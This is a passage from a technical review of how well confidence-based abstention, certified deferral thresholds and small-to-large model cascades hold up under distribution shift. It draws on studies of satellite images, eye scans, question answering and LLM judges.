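On that hospital shift, Koh and colleagues' own model was 93.2% accurate on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on slides from the new one. When they moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the new hospital's slides were not simply harder to classify.

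The gap can also vary within a single familiar test. Rabanser and Papernot measured an excess AURC of 0.107 for Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. It was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, where people and language models agreed least. If users start sending more noisy questions, abstention will work less well even if the subjects stay the same, and a better confidence score can fix only part of that loss.

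### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured larger losses on satellite and aerial images. They compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a simple baseline trained on neither. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on each one's output, using four datasets, then simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities.

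On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and excess AURC was 0.038. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34% and excess AURC rose to 0.187. At the fifth level, accuracy was 15% and excess AURC was 0.201. Blur had a smaller effect. At its worst, accuracy was 47% and excess AURC was 0.148.

Excess AURC is hard to compare between models with different accuracies, because the value for a random score also depends on accuracy. For a model with accuracy *a* and a large test set, random ordering gives an area of 1 − *a* and perfect ordering gives 1 − *a* + *a* ln *a*, so a random score has an excess AURC of −*a* ln *a*. This is about 0.15 for the clean images, 0.37 at the third level of cloud and 0.28 at the fifth. The model's excess AURC was about a quarter of the random value on clean images, half at the third level and 70% at the fifth, so confidence still carried some information under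 the heaviest cloud, but not much.

Lehmann and colleagues also found that deferring the least confident 10% of images stopped improving accuracy as the corruption grew worse. Much of this follows from the models' lower accuracy. Even if every deferred answer were wrong, deferring 10% of images would raise accuracy from 84% to 93%, but only from 15% to just under 17%. Low accuracy cannot explain why deferral lowered accuracy for the baseline under cloud and for three of the satellite encoders under sensor noise.

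Confident errors were a more direct sign of trouble. Lehmann and colleagues counted test images for which the corruption moved the encoder's output by more than the median amount and the classifier gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. On average, 9.9% of test images met these conditions, and a model that abstained only below 0.9 confidence would still answer all of them. The share was about 14% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those trained on ordinary photographs.

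The satellite encoders' outputs changed less when the images were corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this is why the confidence of the classifier on top fell little. The evidence is a correlation across encoders, and Panopticon does not fit it. Its outputs were also stable, but it made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

These results are probably close to a worst case. The corruptions were simulated, and at the highest level cloud covers the whole image, so the only sensible response is to defer. Instead, the classifiers were overconfident, which accounted for nearly all of their average calibration error at that level (0.56 with the satellite encoders and 0.39 with the photograph encoders).

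### Where deferral still works

Abstention often helps under shift, even when it works less well than on familiar data. In the question-answering mixture, using MaxProb to defer about half the questions raised accuracy on the rest from 60% to 80%. With the better correctness predictor, deferring 44% was enough to reach the same accuracy.

Evidence from eye scans is mixed. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The networks sent the scans they were least certain about to an expert. In one test, the researchers left severe cases out of the training data and tested the networks only on those cases. In another, they trained the networks on scans from the United States and tested them on scans from India, where the patients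 and cameras were different.

On familiar US scans, deferring half the cases raised an ordinary network's accuracy on the rest from 88.6% to 95.9%. On the severe cases, deferring half raised accuracy from 74.4% to 93.2%. On the Indian scans, deferring half raised it only from 86.2% to 87.6%, and deferring 70% lowered it to 85.4%.

The next table converts the results of Band and colleagues into the share of a network's errors that reach the expert when the network defers half the scans. Deferring at random would send 50% of the errors to the expert. The dropout method averages five runs of the network, each with random parts switched off. The variational method learns a range of values for each weight and averages five runs with weights drawn from those ranges.

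| Method | US scans | Severe cases | Indian scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| Dropout | 86% | 98% | 55% |
| Average of three networks | 86% | 80% | 70% |
| Variational | 81% | 77% | 75% |

The dropout method was the best of the four on severe cases but hardly better than random on Indian scans, while the variational method did best on the Indian scans and worst on the severe cases. An operator who chose a method based on US scans, or on one kind of shift, could easily choose badly for a different shift. Some methods did poorly even on the severe cases. A variant of the variational method was 52.0% accurate on these cases, and deferring half of them raised this only to 59.3%. Every scan in the severe test shows the disease, so a network cannot raise a false alarm on it.

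### Partial and near-total losses

The scale from perfect to random makes the three studies comparable. The figures below are approximate because they come from each study's average accuracies and curve areas. The rows for eye scans describe the ordinary network.

| Test | Accuracy without deferral | Position between perfect (0%) and random (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, clean | 84% | 25% |
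| Satellite images, strongest blur | 47% | 40% |
| Satellite images, third level of cloud | 34% | 50% |
| Satellite images, fifth level of cloud | 15% | 70% |
| Questions, half SQuAD and half from elsewhere | 60% | 35% |
| Eye scans, United States | 89% | 40% |
| Eye scans, severe cases | 74% | 25% |
| Eye scans, India | 86% | 90% |

In the satellite images, ranking got worse as accuracy fell, but the eye scans did not follow this pattern. The network lost about 14 points of accuracy on severe cases and still ranked its answers well. On the Indian scans, it lost only about 2 points, but its ranking was close to random.

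The loss seems to be partial when the features behind the model's confidence still indicate the same things in the new data. Severe retinopathy shows many of the same signs as moderate retinopathy, only stronger, so a network that has learned those signs can still tell a clear case from a doubtful one. In the question-answering mixture, confidence still worked within each source, and most of the problem came from using one threshold for both sources.

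The loss is nearly total when the new inputs disturb those features, as heavy cloud does. Something similar probably happened with the Indian scans, which were noisier and had visible artefacts from different equipment. Band and colleagues found that a different balance of healthy and diseased patients did not explain how accuracy changed on those scans. They think the cameras or the patients' characteristics may be responsible.

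Checking for a drop in average confidence would not have separated the harmless shift from the harmful one, because the networks were typically more confident on the new scans in both tests. Given a random US scan and a random Indian scan, the ordinary network was more uncertain about the Indian one only 38% of the time. For severe cases the figure was 44%, and with dropout it was 35%, although dropout caught nearly all of the errors there.

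AUROC, the usual measure of a diagnostic model, would also have been misleading. The ordinary network's AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones was 92.2% on the Indian scans and 87.4% on the US scans, so a clinic that checked only this figure would have concluded that the network worked better in India. Band and colleagues found the problem because they had correct diagnoses for the Indian scans and could measure accuracy at each deferral rate. Both accuracy and deferral improved when they used a small set of labelled Indian scans to choose the networks' training settings, without training on those scans.

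## Does a threshold set in one domain hold in another?

An operator who must choose a threshold in advance usually wants assurance that selective risk will stay within the budget. Certification gives a statistical guarantee of this, but only for new inputs from the same source as the labelled ones.

### How to certify a threshold

The operator starts with a calibration set of labelled examples that the model has not trained on, and a list of candidate thresholds. For each candidate, they count how many calibration examples the system would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong. A lucky sample can make a bad threshold look good, so the operator then calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with these counts.

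Suppose *k* of *n* answers are wrong and the operator accepts a 5% chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. The bound is the error rate at which *k* or fewer mistakes would occur only 5% of the time, which is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. The operator keeps the loosest threshold whose bound is within the risk budget.

The table shows an invented example with 500 calibration questions and a budget of 10%.

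| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 11.3% | no |
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 6.2% | yes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 8.3% | yes |
| 0.80 | 300 | 21 | 7% | 9.9% | yes |
| 0.70 | 400 | 36 | 9% | 11.7% | no |

The operator would choose a threshold of 0.80. A threshold of 0.70 also had an observed error rate below 10%, but 400 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%.

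A few dozen labels may not be enough to certify any threshold, as the first row shows. Even if one answer in ten were wrong in the long run, 25 right answers in a row would happen 7% of the time (0.9 to the power of 25 is 0.072), which is more than the 5% the operator accepts. Certifying a 10% budget takes at least 29 answers without a mistake, a 5% budget takes 59, and a 1% budget takes 299. Deferred questions do not count towards these totals, so a system that answers 30% of its inputs needs about 100 labelled examples to reach 29 answers.

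Testing many thresholds and choosing the loosest that passes also raises the chance of choosing a bad one that passed by luck. The fixed-sequence form of Learn-then-Test addresses this by testing thresholds in a set order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. In the table, it would stop at the first row and defer everything, even though the next three thresholds would pass.

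All of these methods assume that the calibration examples and the new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The calculation uses no information about the new inputs, so it gives the same bound when they come from a different source, even though the guarantee no longer applies.

### Two halves of the same dataset

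A threshold gives close to the intended deferral rate when it is set and used on data from the same distribution. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to read a language model's internal state after each token and estimate the chance that the final answer would be right. The system stops and abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold. They repeatedly split a test set into random halves, chose a threshold on one half to give a target deferral rate, and measured the deferral rate on the other. Across two models and two sets of maths problems, the average difference from the target was less than 1.2 percentage points.

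Random halves of one dataset are exchangeable by construction, so this result is expected. It also concerns the deferral rate, not selective risk. When the system deferred 90% of problems, about 1% of its remaining answers were wrong on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the error rate was 36% for one model and 9% for the other. An operator could therefore hit the same deferral target on both sets and get very different error rates.

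In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) certified thresholds for selective risk itself, following the steps described above with 100 candidate thresholds. They call this procedure conformal risk control. They tested three small language models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 four-option school science questions, and used the probability of the chosen option as confidence. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions randomly in half, certified a threshold on one half and measured selective risk on the other. They set a risk budget of 10% and accepted a 5% chance of exceeding it.

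Selective risk averaged between 5% and 7%, well within the budget. Coverage was 85% for Qwen, 70% for Llama and 29% for Gemma. But even without any shift, between 9% and 11% of trials exceeded the budget, about twice the accepted rate. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, though the Clopper–Pearson bound already allows for sample size. Some of the excess probably comes from using the same calibration labels to pick the loosest of 100 thresholds. The test half also adds to it, because its error rate varies by chance and tends to be higher when the calibration half happens to contain fewer mistakes. The shifted results should therefore be compared with a violation rate of about 10%, not 5%.

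Mislabelled calibration examples made the system more cautious. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 57%. Flipping 10% cut it to below 9%. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips mainly turn right answers into apparent errors. A grader who routinely accepted wrong answers would instead make the certified threshold too loose.

### A larger share of hard questions

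Salem and colleagues tested a change in the mix of question difficulty within a single dataset, ARC. They sorted its questions into easy, medium and hard. The calibration set had equal shares of each. In the test set, half the questions were hard, a third were medium and the rest were easy.

They first defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, counting the third of questions on which it was least confident as hard. This makes the result partly automatic, because the shift changes the same score that the threshold uses. They therefore repeated the test with difficulty defined by a different model's confidence. The table shows how often the certified threshold violated the 10% budget.

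| Model | No shift | More hard questions, by own confidence | More hard questions, by another model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

Gemma's results depend heavily on how difficulty is defined. Gemma answered only 29% of questions, so nearly all of its answers were in the easiest third by its own confidence. Adding questions it was unsure about would mostly have added deferrals. But the questions that were hard for Qwen probably included some that Gemma answered confidently and got wrong.

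The violations in the first version of the test were frequent but mostly small. Qwen's average selective risk was 9.9%, up from 7.0% without the shift, and it varied by about three points between trials. The shift had eliminated the safety margin that certification provides, so each trial was about as likely to end in a violation as not.

Average risk can also be within the budget while the risk in one group is well above it. With or without the shift, selective risk in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% in at least 70% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each of the three groups removed the violations for Qwen and Llama and reduced Gemma's from 15% to 11%. When another model defined difficulty, separate thresholds reduced violations to 2% for Qwen and Llama and 7% for Gemma.

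Most of the protection seems to come from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues' full method arranges the groups in a tree, certifies a threshold for each group, and adjusts for the number of groups. Under the shift, it answered 35% of questions for Qwen and 30% for Llama. A single threshold set to answer the same share of questions protected the worst group just as well for both models. The group thresholds were still useful for finding that share, since an operator with a single threshold would not know how strict to make it.

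### New prompts and new question sets

Changing the prompt did more damage than changing the mixture. Salem and colleagues certified a threshold for Qwen with a standard prompt, then applied it to the same kind of questions with two other prompts. A formally worded prompt raised selective risk only slightly, from 7.3% to 7.8%. A prompt that asked the model to reason step by step raised it to 20.3%, twice the budget.

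They explain that reasoning spreads the model's probability more widely, even when its answer is right. That fits the drop in coverage from 87% to 67%, but lower confidence alone should have reduced the number of wrong answers. Instead, wrong answers rose from about 6 per 100 questions with the standard prompt to 14 with the reasoning prompt. The same confidence score must therefore have meant a lower chance of being right. A threshold recertified on the new prompt met the budget again, but at much lower coverage.

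Moving a threshold to a different test can instead make the system too cautious. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, has ten options per question and is much harder than ARC for these models. Llama answered 28.8% of ARC questions with a threshold certified on MMLU-Pro, compared with 69.5% with one certified on ARC. Qwen and Gemma answered none with their MMLU-Pro thresholds. A simpler explanation than the one Salem and colleagues give, a larger difference in scores between the two tests, is that both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no useful threshold could be certified there. The models also answered no questions when a threshold set on one collection of open-ended trivia was applied to another, even with 500 labelled examples from the new collection, so that failure cannot be due to the move alone.

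Tests within ARC show the effect of direction more clearly. When difficulty was defined by another model, a threshold certified on easy questions gave Qwen a selective risk of 23.3% on hard ones. When difficulty was defined by the model's own confidence, thresholds set on hard questions led the system to defer every easy one, although answering them all would have given an error rate of 0.8%.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same pattern with two sets of factual questions. The study used 12 versions of open language models from different stages of post-training. Each model answered a question and then judged, in a new conversation, whether that answer was correct. Moon took the probability the model gave to "correct", used labelled questions to convert it into an estimated chance of being right, and kept the answer only if this estimate exceeded a threshold.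 The conversion never reverses the order of two answers, so labels from the wrong dataset can only change where the threshold falls in that order.

Moon scored the results by a version of the exam rule described earlier, with a threshold of 0.75. With labels from both TriviaQA and PopQA, the method answered 17% of a mixed set of questions and got 82% of those right. Moon then fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions ranged from popular subjects to obscure ones. The models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored lower than if they had never answered, so on average fewer than 75% of their answers were right. When Moon fitted the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the models were merely cautious.

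An operator might therefore calibrate on questions at least as hard as the ones they expect, which favours extra deferrals over hidden errors. This is only a rule of thumb, because no threshold chosen on other scans, however difficult, would have fixed the near-random ranking on the Indian eye scans.

### Nine shifted environments

The experiments in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cover a wider range of shifts. The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, to choose from a list of options on four familiar tasks: sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, and answering ARC questions. The nine test environments changed the inputs in four ways:

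- new domains: bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents (Banking77), financial tweets with 20 topics (Twitter-Fin), and MMLU
- changed class frequencies: news stories with the most common topic 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest
- requests outside the list: a set of user requests, half of which fit none of the named intents, so that "none of the above" is correct
- harmless changes to the options: a different order, different wording, or an added option that nearly duplicates another

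The thresholds were certified by fixed-sequence Learn-then-Test, with a 10% risk budget and a 10% accepted chance of exceeding it. The calibration data came from the four familiar tasks and two others that served as examples of shift. Each model had three trained versions, which gave 27 tests per model. If the data had been exchangeable, at most about three of those tests would have been expected to exceed the budget.

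The researchers compared two confidence scores. The first, MaxProb, was the highest probability assigned to any option. The second came from a small model that predicted errors from MaxProb, the gap between the two highest probabilities, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. The table shows averages over the nine environments.

| Model | Score | Coverage | Selective risk | Violations (of 27) | AURC |
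|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | MaxProb | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-4B | MaxProb | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-4B | Learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 | 0.096 |

The AURC column shows that the two scores ranked answers about equally well within each environment. On the larger model, MaxProb ranked them slightly better but still led to more violations. The scores differed in how well a fixed threshold carried over from one environment to another, perhaps because only the learned score accounts for the number of options.

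The 27 tests are not independent, because the three versions of each model answered the same questions. With MaxProb, the smaller model had 15 violations, five in each version. The result also depends on the model. When the researchers skipped the training on the four tasks, MaxProb caused no violations at a 10% budget for Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini, a model from a different family.

For some tasks, the choice of score hardly matters. On Banking77 and Twitter-Fin, even among the 5% of answers in which Qwen3-0.6B was most confident, 30–60% were wrong. No practical threshold can bring the error rate within a 10% limit, so the only safe policy is to defer everything. In a simulated stream of inputs, the learned score deferred everything on both tasks.

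It did worse on MMLU, which has four options per question and looks much like ARC. In the same simulation, the smaller model answered 18% of the MMLU questions and got 27% of those wrong. The larger one answered 67% and got 16% of those wrong. The learned score probably drops for long lists of intents because they look unusual, but not for hard questions in a familiar format.

A third rule used conformal prediction sets, which are lists of options built to include the right answer at a chosen rate, called the set coverage. The system answered only when the list contained a single option, and it exceeded the 10% budget in 14 tests with the smaller model and 9 with the larger. Set coverage is an average over all inputs, including those the system defers, so it does not limit selective risk even when the data are exchangeable.

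### What violation counts leave out

Some of the best-looking results in the *SHIFT-JEV* experiments came from answering few or no inputs, since a system that answers nothing cannot violate a risk budget. The full system used a learned score with extra signals and relied mainly on thresholds certified on the four familiar tasks. At a 5% budget, it had no violations in 27 tests with either model, but it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger.

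The cause was a shortage of calibration data. With between 60 and 350 answered examples, the upper bound fell below 5% only if the observed error rate was below about 2–3%. For four of the six trained models, no candidate threshold met this requirement. For the fifth, the strictest candidate failed and ended the sequence, although looser ones would have passed, as in the invented example above. The sixth model had a certified threshold, at which it answered 17% of the familiar inputs.

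Another confidence score, called energy, also had no violations at budgets of 5% and 10%, but only because no threshold passed certification and the system answered nothing. Certification failed because the score ranked wrong answers above right ones about three times out of four. Energy measures how much probability the model gives to all the options together, which is weak evidence of whether the chosen one is right. At a 20% budget, the larger model answered some questions, and the energy score violated the budget in 9 of 27 tests.

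Any count of violations should therefore be reported with coverage. Judged on both, the best result at a 10% budget came from certifying one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the two examples of shift, then applying the stricter one to every input. This gave three violations at 33% coverage with the smaller model and two at 53% with the larger. The researchers found this rule only after looking at their results and have not tested it on new kinds of shift.

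Chance differences between trained versions of a system can also matter more than the choice of calibration data. When the researchers certified the larger model's learned score on the familiar tasks alone, violations rose from three to six. Five of the six came from one of the three trained versions, and another had none. An operator trains and calibrates a system once and cannot know which of these versions they have.

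The counts also exclude a tenth environment, in which the researchers removed the correct option from familiar questions. Every answer there is wrong, so answering even one question violates the budget. With the certified MaxProb threshold, both models still answered about 65% of these questions. With the learned score, the smaller model answered 64% and the larger one 83%.

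## What goes wrong when a small model hands over to a larger one?

A model can decide whether to abstain using only the chance that its own answer is right. In a cascade, the decision to defer also depends on how accurate the larger model is likely to be, and a distribution shift can change the accuracy of both models.

### The best rule for two models

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the deferral rule with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that on a given input the small model is right with probability *p*₁ and the larger one with probability *p*₂. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1, and let *c* be the extra cost of calling the larger model, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − *p*₁, and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − *p*₂ + *c*. Deferring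 is therefore better when

*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*

The choice on one input does not affect the others, so making the better choice on each input gives the lowest total. If the larger model is always right, *p*₂ is 1 and the condition becomes *p*₁ < 1 − *c*, which is Chow's rule.

The table shows two invented queries. A wrong answer costs $10 and a call to the larger model costs $0.50, so *c* is 0.05.

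| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small model is right | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Chance that the larger model is right | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Gain from deferring | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Expected cost if the system keeps the answer | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| Expected cost if it defers | $4.70 | $0.80 |

The best policy keeps A and defers B, for a total cost of $5.30. No threshold on the small model's confidence can produce this policy, because any threshold that defers B also defers A. A threshold of 0.60 defers only A and costs $7.20, more than the $7.00 cost of never deferring. The small model's scores are perfectly calibrated here and rank its own answers correctly, but that ranking is the wrong order for choosing what to defer.

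Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that confidence alone gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and deferral rate if *p*₁ ranks inputs in the same order as *p*₁ − *p*₂. The two rankings match, for example, when the larger model is equally reliable on every input. Confidence-based deferral can fail when the larger model is a specialist. In one of their experiments, the larger network was trained on photographs of dogs and only a small fraction of the other photographs, and confidence-based deferral sent it pictures of other things that the small network handled better. Deferral can also fail when some inputs are so noisy that neither model can do better than guess, because the small model's low confidence sends them to the larger model with no gain in accuracy.

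Distribution shift is the third case they identify. It can make the small model's probabilities wrong, and it can also make a general-purpose larger model behave like a specialist, still strong on some of the new inputs but weak on others. A threshold tuned when the larger model was reliable everywhere would then be misleading, even if the small model's confidence were still accurate.

### Predicting where the larger model does better

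Calling the larger model on every input to find out how well it does would defeat the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a very small network to estimate the gain from the first model's output alone. Its inputs were the first model's predicted class, its ten highest probabilities and how spread out the probabilities were. They tried three training targets:

- the difference in correctness, which is 1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the small one is, and 0 otherwise
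- the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct class
- the larger model's top probability, from which the rule then subtracts the small model's

All three need examples that both models have answered, and the first two also need the correct labels. The researchers used 5,000 such examples for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

One experiment simulated a shift by making some CIFAR-100 classes rare in training. Common classes kept 500 training images each and rare ones had 50, while the test set had equal numbers of every class. In one version, half of the 100 classes were rare, and their share of the images rose from 9% in training to 50% in testing. In another, three quarters were rare, and their share rose from 23% to 75%. The cascade used two networks of the same type, with 8 and 56 layers.

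Without a shift, the learned rules did little or no better than confidence. They outperformed confidence with rare classes, especially the rule trained on the difference in correctness. The larger network handled rare classes better, and this rule learned to defer them to it. The published results are curves without exact figures. Jitkrittum and colleagues call the improvement significant, but Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, say that these experiments show little improvement over the small model's confidence.

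The learned rules also have weaknesses. In one test with the dog specialist, the rule trained on the difference in correctness worked on its training images but failed on new ones, although it had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. The third target also has a problem because the specialist was sometimes highly confident about photographs that did not show dogs. The simulated shift changed only how often each class appeared, and Jitkrittum and colleagues left unfamiliar kinds of input to future work.

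Warren and Dras estimated the larger model's reliability from the question. They paired Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained a much smaller model to predict the larger one's confidence before the system calls it. A final classifier combined this prediction with signals from inside the 13-billion-parameter model. On multiple-choice questions, the method reduced deferrals to the larger model by up to 42.5%. But they trained the predictor on questions from the same task, and such a predictor can fail on an unfamiliar task, just as confidence can.

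### Three failures on damaged images

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* reports the most direct test of a cascade under shift. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann paired a small image network with the larger ResNet-18 and trained both on clean CIFAR images. They then trained the small network further, so that it would stay confident when it was right and spread its probability evenly across classes when it was wrong. In every test, the cascade kept the small network's answer if its top probability was at least 0.7.

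Some tests used single images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage at five severities. Others used sequences of 30 frames in which the damage built up gradually. The table shows the cascade's accuracy and, where the researchers reported it, its deferral rate.

| Images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 deferral rate | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
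| Clean | 92% | 50.5% | 74% | 78.7% |
| Weather effects, mildest to most severe | 90% to 75% | – | 68% to 42% | – |
| Noise, mildest to most severe | 58% to 38% | – | 46% to 10% | – |
| Gradual damage | 80–85% | 34–39% | 51–59% | 59–62% |

On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the small network chose poorly which images to defer, even though the larger network, ResNet-18, was still useful. ResNet-18 alone was 84% accurate under the mildest noise, but the cascade of the two networks did not exceed about 58% at any noise level. Mitra and colleagues scored deferral quality on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, and the score fell from 0.686 on clean images to about 0.35 under noise. The small network kept many images that ResNet-18 would have classified correctly.

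The reported figures for the small network on these images conflict. One is an accuracy of 67%, and the other is a 27-point gap behind ResNet-18, which would make its accuracy 57%. The lower figure is more plausible, because a cascade that defers better than at random should be at least as accurate as the weaker of its two models.

Under severe noise on CIFAR-100, both networks were less than 10% accurate, so deferring to ResNet-18 used more energy and corrected almost nothing. The system should have stopped relying on either network, whereas sending more images to the larger network would have helped with the failure on CIFAR-10. An operator who saw only the cascade's falling accuracy could not tell the two failures apart, but could find out which response was right by testing the larger network on a small labelled sample of the new images.

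Gradual damage to the images caused a third failure, in which the cascade deferred less as its accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, its error rate rose from about 8% to between 15% and 20%, while its deferral rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. Its predictions also changed less often from one frame to the next. Under weather effects, these changes fell by 67% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100. An operator who monitored only compute use and stability would have thought the system was improving. The extra training had taught the small network to be unsure when it was wrong on clean images, but this did not carry over well to damaged ones.

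The study used only one pair of networks for each dataset, and the reported variation is between types of damage, not between training runs. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the number of classes determines which failure occurs, but two datasets are not enough to establish that. They also report that the cascade cut emissions tenfold on clean CIFAR-100 images, which is hard to reconcile with it sending 79% of images to the larger network.

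### When both models make the same mistakes

A larger model can correct a small model's mistake only if it gets that input right. Suppose a small model gets 80 of 100 inputs right and a larger one gets 90 right. If their errors are unrelated, the larger model will be right on about 18 of the small model's 20 mistakes, and perfect deferral would give about 98 right answers. If the larger model's ten mistakes are all among the small model's 20, it can correct only ten, and the cascade cannot be more accurate than the larger model alone. Measuring each model's accuracy separately would not distinguish these two cases.

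Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for errors that language models and decision models share. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. They tested two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity, on 5,003 judgments about the quality of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. They compared both with three low-priced language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much to run as the decision models.

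The researchers took the 84 rating judgments on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven sets. The language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. For the Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48% or so. Deferring these cases would therefore have added cost and usually returned the same wrong answer. Some of the errors may reflect disputed labels. Several people had rated the text in 72 of the Jev cases, and they disagreed with each other in 62 of them.

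Jev's confidence was still somewhat informative. On six of the seven rating sets, a random correct judgment had higher confidence than a random wrong one 57% to 70% of the time. But even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. With more expensive language models as the second stage, the largest gain over the best judge at either price level was 1.7 points. The cascades were more useful for saving money. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

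Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had better results with the same first stage. They asked Jev which of two answers was better and deferred to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI reasoning model, when Jev's confidence was below 0.9, a threshold they had chosen using 96 pairs of answers. On 1,610 new pairs, the cascade was 93.4% accurate and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was 92.5% accurate.

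Jev and GPT-6 also shared more errors than expected by chance. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs that test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, Jev made 75 mistakes and GPT-6 made 24. If their errors had been unrelated, both models would have been wrong on about five pairs, but both were wrong on 15. GPT-6 still corrected Jev's other 60 mistakes. The task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A reasoning model can work through a maths problem that Jev has to judge without working through it, but reasoning helps less in predicting what rating people gave an essay.

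*SHIFT-JEV* notes that neither study tested decision models under distribution shift. The closest evidence comes from changes of style and task in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Among Jev's verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was written more elaborately, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was. On pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate, a threshold of 0.9 would make the cascade one point less accurate than GPT-6 alone. Closing that gap would take a threshold of about 0.99, which defers 76% of the pairs.

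On another task, deferring to a larger model would not have helped. The task was to detect made-up information in general replies without a reference text. Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56.0%, when guessing would have given 50%. Their average confidence was 0.91 and 0.96, and Jev's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all. Both stages failed, as on the noisy CIFAR-100 images, but here most of the errors would have been accepted because confidence was high.

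*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends two checks before building a cascade. If the first model is less than 60% accurate, a cascade won't help, and if the correlation between the two models' errors is above 80%, a cascade will help little. In one cascade it describes, the first model's accuracy was close to chance, and the cascade had to defer 92–100% of its inputs to meet its accuracy target. Both checks use data from before deployment, so an operator would need to repeat them when the inputs change.

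### When the last stage is a person

Many cascades end with a person. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) describe a system with a small language model, a larger one and a human expert. They choose its thresholds to minimise the sum of the chance of an error in an answer the system gives, the cost of computation, and a fixed penalty for each question that goes to the expert. The penalty per question does not rise with the expert's workload, and the formula sets no limit on how many questions can go to the expert.

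A real team can defer only a limited number of items, and deferral rates can vary widely between tasks. At the same threshold of 0.9, the cascade that Li and colleagues tested deferred 25% of pairs from RewardBench, which includes many ordinary chat replies, and 65% of pairs from JudgeBench. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found a similar contrast with Claude Opus 5.5 as the second stage. A cascade matched Opus on a test of instruction following while deferring 17% of items, but scored two points lower on JudgeBench even after deferring 60%.

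Suppose a team of people replaces GPT-6 in the first of these systems. The system receives 1,000 cases a day, and the team can review 300. The system defers 25% of ordinary cases and 65% of harder ones.

| Share of harder cases | Deferred per day | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | room for 50 more |
| 12.5% | 300 | no room left |
| 20% | 330 | grows by 30 a day |
| 50% | 450 | grows by 150 a day |
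| 100% | 650 | grows by 350 a day |

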